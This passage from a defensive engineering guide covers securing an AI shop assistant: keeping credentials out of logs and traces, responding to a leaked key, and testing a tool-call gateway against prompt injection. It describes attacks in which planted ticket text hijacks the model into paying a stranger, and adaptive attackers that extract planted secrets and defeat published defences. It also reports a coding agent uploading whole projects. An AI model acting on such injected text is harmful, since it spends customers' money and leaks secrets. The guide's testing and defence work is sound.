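A broker can't protect a key that someone types into the chat. Sonar's *Your Secrets Are Leaking to AI Coding Agents* describes pasted text as one of the two worst routes for leaks. Typically, a developer pastes in a failing request that includes the key and asks what is wrong.

Suppose Sam, a developer at the shop, does this with the payment key. The staff assistant calls the model four times before it answers, because it also looks up an order and searches the help pages. Software resends the whole conversation each time, so all four calls contain the key. If every system records what it receives, the copies are:

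| Place | What it keeps | Copies of the key | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application log | Sam's message as it arrived | 1 | The shop's developers |
| Trace, a timed record of each step the agent took | The context of every model call | 4 | The developers, and the company that hosts the traces |
| Model provider | Every request, for as long as the contract allows | 4 | Some of the provider's staff |
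| Evaluation dataset, a collection of old conversations for testing new versions | The conversation, which someone saved because the answer was poor | 1 | Everyone who works on the assistant |

Pasting the key once has produced ten copies, not counting backups. The last copy, in the developers' tests, may do the most damage over time, because every test of a new model sends the key to a provider again and creates new traces. Teams also tend to keep their tests for years.

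How long a provider keeps requests depends on the product and the contract, so the shop has to check the terms for each service it uses. It should also check what its tools send. Sonar reports that a researcher found Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI, uploading developers' entire projects, including a test password planted to detect such uploads.

### What to record

Many teams collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. As of 2025, its conventions for generative AI leave out the system prompt, messages, tool arguments and tool results by default, but traces can still include details such as the model's name and the number of tokens. A developer who wants the content can put it in the trace, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. The second option lets a team show traces to every developer and the content to only a few.

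In OpenTelemetry's own Python libraries, the environment variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` controls whether message content is recorded. Other companies' libraries have their own switches, and some record everything unless a developer turns recording off. A team should therefore check a real trace for message content instead of relying on the standard's default.

Software should remove secrets before it writes a record, because a later clean-up can miss backups and copies that other systems have made. It can search the text for anything that looks like a key. This works for services whose keys start with a recognisable prefix, but 44.6% of the secrets that GitGuardian found in 2025 matched none of its detectors for particular services. It found those with broader rules that search for random-looking text and for surrounding text that suggests a secret, but these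 rules raise more false alarms.

It is safer to deny by default here too, and record only the fields on an approved list. OpenTelemetry's collector, a program that receives traces and passes them on, has a redaction component that can drop every field not on such a list, or all fields if the list is empty. This is a good second check, but the application should filter first because any text that reaches the collector has already left the application.

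Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorisation headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses, and signed links, which give access to anyone who has them. They would keep the name of the connection, the policy decision, and an identifier that links records of the same request. For Maria's refund, the shop could record:

```
{
  "request_id": "7f3a91",
  "customer": "maria",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
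  "order_id": "4417",
  "amount": 3800,
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "refund-own-order",
  "connection": "payments",
  "context_documents": ["ticket-8812", "refund-policy-v6"]
}
```

Free text, such as the body of an email, could contain anything, so the log can store a hash of it instead. An investigator who later obtains the email can then confirm that it is the same one. An ordinary hash is unsafe for short values such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and compare the results. A keyed hash prevents this because nobody can compute it without the secret key.

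### Can investigators work from a redacted log?

Leaving all content out of the log would protect customers' privacy, but the log would also lack the planted text, and the shop might be unable to explain why its assistant paid a stranger.

The shop can remove credentials from every record without making an investigation harder. An investigator needs to know which key the broker used and when, and an identifier for the key is enough. Deciding what to remove is harder for tickets, emails and answers, because they contain personal details as well as evidence.

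The shop could keep the full text of all calls for 30 days and the approved fields for a year. It might encrypt the text, let only two named people open it, record each time they do, and delete it after the 30 days unless an alert has marked it for investigation. This is a better compromise than keeping full text only for refused calls, which would save space but miss the most important cases, because a successful attack consists of calls that the gateway allowed.

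If the shop discovered a wrongful refund after three months, the text would be gone, but the record would still list the documents that were in the context, and the man's ticket might still be in the ticket system. The shop could rely on that ticket only if it kept old versions, because an attacker could edit the ticket after the payment.

Deleting text can also conflict with a hash-chained log, since removing a record breaks the chain. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the sensitive parts of each record and can erase them without removing the record. The shop could then delete Maria's details at her request and still show that nobody had removed a refund from the log.

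### What to do after a leak

The first step after a leak is to revoke the key, before deleting any copies. Nobody can be sure of finding every copy, but a revoked key is useless wherever it is. Chen and colleagues found that credentials which developers had removed from 107 projects survived in more than 50 independent copies of those projects. GitGuardian found that some credentials exposed in software registries still worked after the registries were no longer public.

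Many organisations never take this step. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Its explanation is that teams are afraid of breaking something, because they have copied the same credential into many places. On computers that one attack had compromised, each working secret appeared in about eight places on average. With a broker, the shop has only one place to update. For Sam's paste, the full response would be:

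1. **Revoke the key.** The shop creates a new key, gives it to the broker and cancels the old one, along with any tokens that came from it. If this takes more than a few minutes, it should cancel the old key first and accept that refunds will stop for a while.
2. **Look for misuse.** Staff search the payment system's own records for requests that did not come from the broker. They also look for anything an intruder could have created, such as another key or a changed payout account, because these may keep working after the first key is dead.
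3. **Delete the copies.** Staff work through the log, the traces and the evaluation dataset, then the backups and any memory or search index that stored the conversation, and ask the model provider to delete its copies. They should first save a redacted record of when and where the key appeared, since the original traces are evidence.
4. **Close the route.** The chat software could compare each message with keyed hashes of the shop's own keys, and refuse to send a message that contains one.

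## How does a team test that the controls work?

The abuse case for the planted ticket already includes one test, which sends the gateway a forbidden refund request and checks that no money moves. The gateway could pass that test and still refuse Maria's genuine refund, or approve every refund while its policy service is down.

### Four tests from one abuse case

The shop can turn the case into four tests, all run against a copy of the system with a simulated payment service.

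| Test | What the team does | What counts as a pass | Needs a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Sends the gateway a £45 refund on the man's order during Maria's session | The gateway refuses and no money moves | No |
| End to end | Plants the man's text where the assistant will read it, then asks for help as Maria, many times | No attempt pays the man | Yes |
| Ordinary refund | Requests £38 on Maria's order | The payment service pays £38 once | No |
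| Outage | Stops the policy service and requests the same £38 | The gateway refuses and no money moves | No |

For the policy test, the team assumes that an attacker has already hijacked the model, so they can write the forbidden call by hand. The gateway's decision depends only on the call, the session and the shop's records, so the same request gets the same result every time. The test also takes little enough compute to run on every code change. The team can add variants, such as a refund above the price paid, a second refund on the same order, or the NaN amount that got past ScopeGate's prototype.

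These requests should enter the system at the same point as the assistant's own calls. A test that calls the policy code directly will still pass even if a developer forgot to connect that code to the gateway.

Direct tests can also find gaps that live attacks miss. Agenra's first policy lacked a rule about where an email's text came from, but none of the live attacks that Shivakumar and colleagues ran exploited this. They exposed the gap later by replaying calls, and the corrected policy still allowed the six legitimate cases.

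The ordinary refund test is necessary because a gateway that refuses everything would pass the policy test. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a benchmark of credential leaks, similarly found that restrictive policies can reduce leaks by making agents less willing to act. Agents that avoided a phishing site rarely went on to finish the task through a trusted one. In the end-to-end test, the shop should therefore check both that Maria gets her £38 and that the man gets nothing.

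The outage test uses Maria's refund because the gateway would refuse the man's refund even with the policy service running, so refusing his wouldn't show how the gateway handles an outage. The team should repeat the test with a slow reply, a garbled reply and a failed order lookup, then restore the service and check that a retry pays Maria exactly once.

### Running the end-to-end test

The end-to-end test is statistical because a model can respond differently to the same text. It is also a poor test of the gateway if the model is rarely hijacked. At the 0.2% success rate measured for Opus 5, 100 attempts would produce no hijack 82% of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82).

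The team should therefore count each stage separately:

1. The planted text entered the model's context.
2. The model requested the forbidden refund.
3. The gateway refused it.
4. Money moved.

The first count matters because an agent can pass a test without ever reaching the planted attack. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' trials, an agent on Claude Haiku reached only 12 of 18 planted attacks, so its passes on the other six are not evidence of resistance. In the shop, the permission filter should keep the man's old ticket out of Maria's session, so to test the model as well, testers have to plant the text in a delivery note or a help page, or use the support staff's version.

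The count of successful attacks should come from the payment records. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, compared AgentDojo's reported attack success rate with the malicious calls that ran. In one set of tasks with a Llama model, the benchmark reported a 10.5% success rate although no malicious calls ran, because it can count attempted calls as successes. It also missed some real harm, including payments diverted to payees the user already knew.

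Language models are also unreliable at judging whether an attack succeeded. In *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), two models read the transcripts of attacks on a simulated bank, and one missed 35.6% of the forbidden payments that the transfer records confirmed.

Uchibeke's study is a good example of the comparison a team needs, although its author works for the company behind the control it tests. Uchibeke took 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest with prizes and replayed them on 14 models, with and without a policy check on each payment. Where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models alone made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs. With the check, they made none in 69,297 runs, while 25,370 permitted payments still went through. A team needs to count both the forbidden payments made without the check and the permitted payments made with it, because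 a zero alone could mean that the attacks were weak or that the check blocked everything.

### Planted test secrets

To test whether credentials leak, the team can plant fake ones, often called canaries, and search for them afterwards. Each one should look like a real key but give access to nothing. The team uses a different canary in each place so that it can tell where a leaked string came from. The shop might put one in the broker's test vault, one in a configuration file and one in a tool's error message.

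The team then runs ordinary conversations and attacks, and searches all the output: answers, emails, image addresses, logs, traces, saved conversations and outgoing network traffic. Debugging output caused most of the leaks that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills, so it deserves particular attention. Mellafe Zuvic generated fresh canaries for the tests and used destinations that could not receive real traffic, so even a successful attack leaked nothing.

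The team knows every planted secret, so it can search for exact matches and common encodings. The search would still miss a secret that a model reveals through yes-or-no answers.

A test that finds no leak is reassuring only if it could have detected one. Kenney and colleagues paired their leak checks with an authorised call that had to succeed, because a program with no network access would also pass them. The team should test its search for leaked secrets in the same way, by planting one secret in a log and confirming that the search finds it.

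Tests with planted secrets also show that prompts protect real secrets poorly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that revised its approach over many rounds extracted every planted secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It took no more than ten rounds with Gemini and GPT-5.4. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user received it, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result supports using such a filter as a second layer of defence, but storing a key in a prompt is still unsafe.

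### What zero failures can prove

The 3/n rule, used earlier for the browser test, follows from the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts, (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a rate below 1%, a team therefore needs about 300 attempts without a success, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%.

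| Result with no successes | n | Upper bound (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on ScopeGate | 48 | 6.3% |
| Browser scenarios for Opus 5 with auto mode | 129 | 2.3% |
| Attackers' sessions in Uchibeke's study | 790 | 0.38% |
| Runs in Uchibeke's study | 69,297 | 0.0043% |

The last two rows give different bounds for the same result, zero forbidden payments. Uchibeke quotes the higher bound because runs based on the same attacker's session are not independent. Without the policy check, all 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Counting every run as a separate trial would make the evidence look almost 90 times stronger than it is.

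The shop also needs to choose n carefully in its own test. If the model requests the forbidden refund in 9 of 300 attempts and the gateway refuses all nine, the bound for the whole system is about 1%. But the gateway has received only nine forbidden requests, so the exact formula gives a bound of 28% for the gateway alone. The direct policy test provides much better evidence about the gateway.

The formula also assumes the attempts are a random sample of the attacks the system will face. Mellafe Zuvic chose the 48 attacks on ScopeGate to cover known tricks, so the 6% is not the chance that the next attack will work. A set without the NaN amount could have given the faulty prototype a perfect score too. For fixed rules, a list of the conditions and kinds of bad value the team has tested is more useful than a percentage.

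The bound can also overstate the risk. Anthropic selected its 129 browser scenarios so that the model would always be exposed to an attack written by professionals. Most web pages are far less dangerous, but an attacker who studies a particular product could write more effective attacks than those professionals did.

### Attackers who adapt

Many published tests use a fixed set of attacks, which can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. They used automated attackers that repeatedly revise a text based on how well it scores, and also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

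| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text in the prompt is trusted | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

The human participants were still the best attackers. Together they broke every scenario in a selected set, on which the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling testers how the defence works, since a real attacker may find out. The shop could give two colleagues the refund rules, let them spend a day trying to get money out of the test system, and record how long they tried.

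Later studies also found large gaps between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks, though not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small Qwen model. The most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini.

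An adaptive attack may fail only because the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting injection, reports trying an automated attacker that never received a useful signal about which texts came closer to working. The paper does not count that failure as evidence of robustness, and other developers should treat such failures the same way.

None of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* was a fixed policy on tool calls, so its results do not apply to the shop's gateway. The direct evidence on such policies is more favourable but thin. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which reduced the mean attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. However, the study used one hand-written attack, and it describes the contrast with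 other defences as suggestive. With Progent, task completion in the office setting also fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

Progent failed a different test. To save space, agent software often replaces a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Progent's model drafts its policy from the user's request, and *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested Progent with the summary in place of that request. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 without it. The shop's ownership rule doesn't have this weakness, because it uses order records instead of the conversation.

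### When to test again

The compaction result shows that a team may need to retest even if it has changed neither the model nor the rules. The policy, ordinary refund and outage tests can run on every code change. Other changes call for specific tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model settings | End-to-end tests and the search for planted secrets |
| New tool | The abuse-case lists, then policy tests for the new tool |
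| New data source | End-to-end tests with text planted in that source, and a check on who may read it |
| New tool description | The test that the gateway blocks unapproved text, then end-to-end tests with the approved version |
| New way of shortening or storing conversations | End-to-end tests in which the planted text arrives early in a long conversation |

A model provider can change which model answers a request. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 9.26% of attacks succeeded in its coding test, but a safety classifier had sent 95% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer instead. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these may have been easier cases because the classifier had not flagged them. A team that tested only Fable 5.1's own answers would have missed all the successful attacks.

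The card also corrects an error in earlier results. Gray Swan had labelled some tests "without thinking", but a change in the default settings had switched thinking on. Teams should therefore record which model answered each test request and with which settings. They should also run the end-to-end test on a schedule, because a change like this may not be announced.

### What to watch in production

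After release, the easiest figure to collect is the refusal rate (refused calls divided by all calls). A sudden rise could mean an attack, a faulty rule or a new feature that nobody has written a rule for. A fall to zero is also suspicious, because the gateway may have stopped checking calls.

False refusals need a different denominator, the number of legitimate requests. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) measures them as the share of 900 authorised tasks that its defence blocked, and counts a timeout as a block if all three retries fail. In production, staff have to decide which refused calls were legitimate. Suppose the gateway receives 1,000 refund requests in a week and refuses 20, of which staff judge 15 to be legitimate. If the 980 it allowed were all legitimate too, the false refusal rate is 15/995, or 1.5%. In a busier system, staff could review a random sample of the refusals.

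No calls should bypass the gateway, but the gateway's own log can't show whether any did, so the shop has to compare it with the payment system's records. Every refund should match one approved request. Any refund without a match came by another route, such as an old script that still has a key. For emails and web requests, the team can compare the gateway's log with network records.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose further measures, including the time it takes to contain an attack. The shop can measure this in a drill by planting a test refund that should raise an alert and timing how long staff take to suspend the assistant's access.

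### Reporting the gaps

A list of controls can give a false impression of safety if some of them are not switched on. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications — Coverage Mapping* (2026) checks an April version of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit against ten OWASP risks, and finds none fully covered, nine partly covered and one outside the toolkit's scope. For six of the ten, the toolkit had code that could detect a problem but was not connected to anything that would stop it.

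Microsoft calls the mapping an internal self-assessment and not an audit. It uses OWASP's 2023 categories, and later versions of the toolkit may have closed some of the gaps. Its method is still worth copying. Two independent reviews of the code looked for controls against each risk, and testers then tried to bypass every control they found. The shop could find gaps like these with its own tests:

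| Gap in the April version | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|
| In most set-ups, nothing called the rate limiter | Make more calls than the limit allows |
| The gateway ignored the scanner that detects changed tool descriptions | Change a description while the agent is running |
| The audit log stored every tool argument in full | Put a planted secret in an argument and search the log |

A team's own report should give the same detail for each abuse case and list what the team has not tested. For the planted ticket, the shop might write that the policy test passes on every code change. It might also write that the man received no money in 300 end-to-end attempts, although the model requested his refund in nine of them, and that nobody has tried an attack spread over several tickets.
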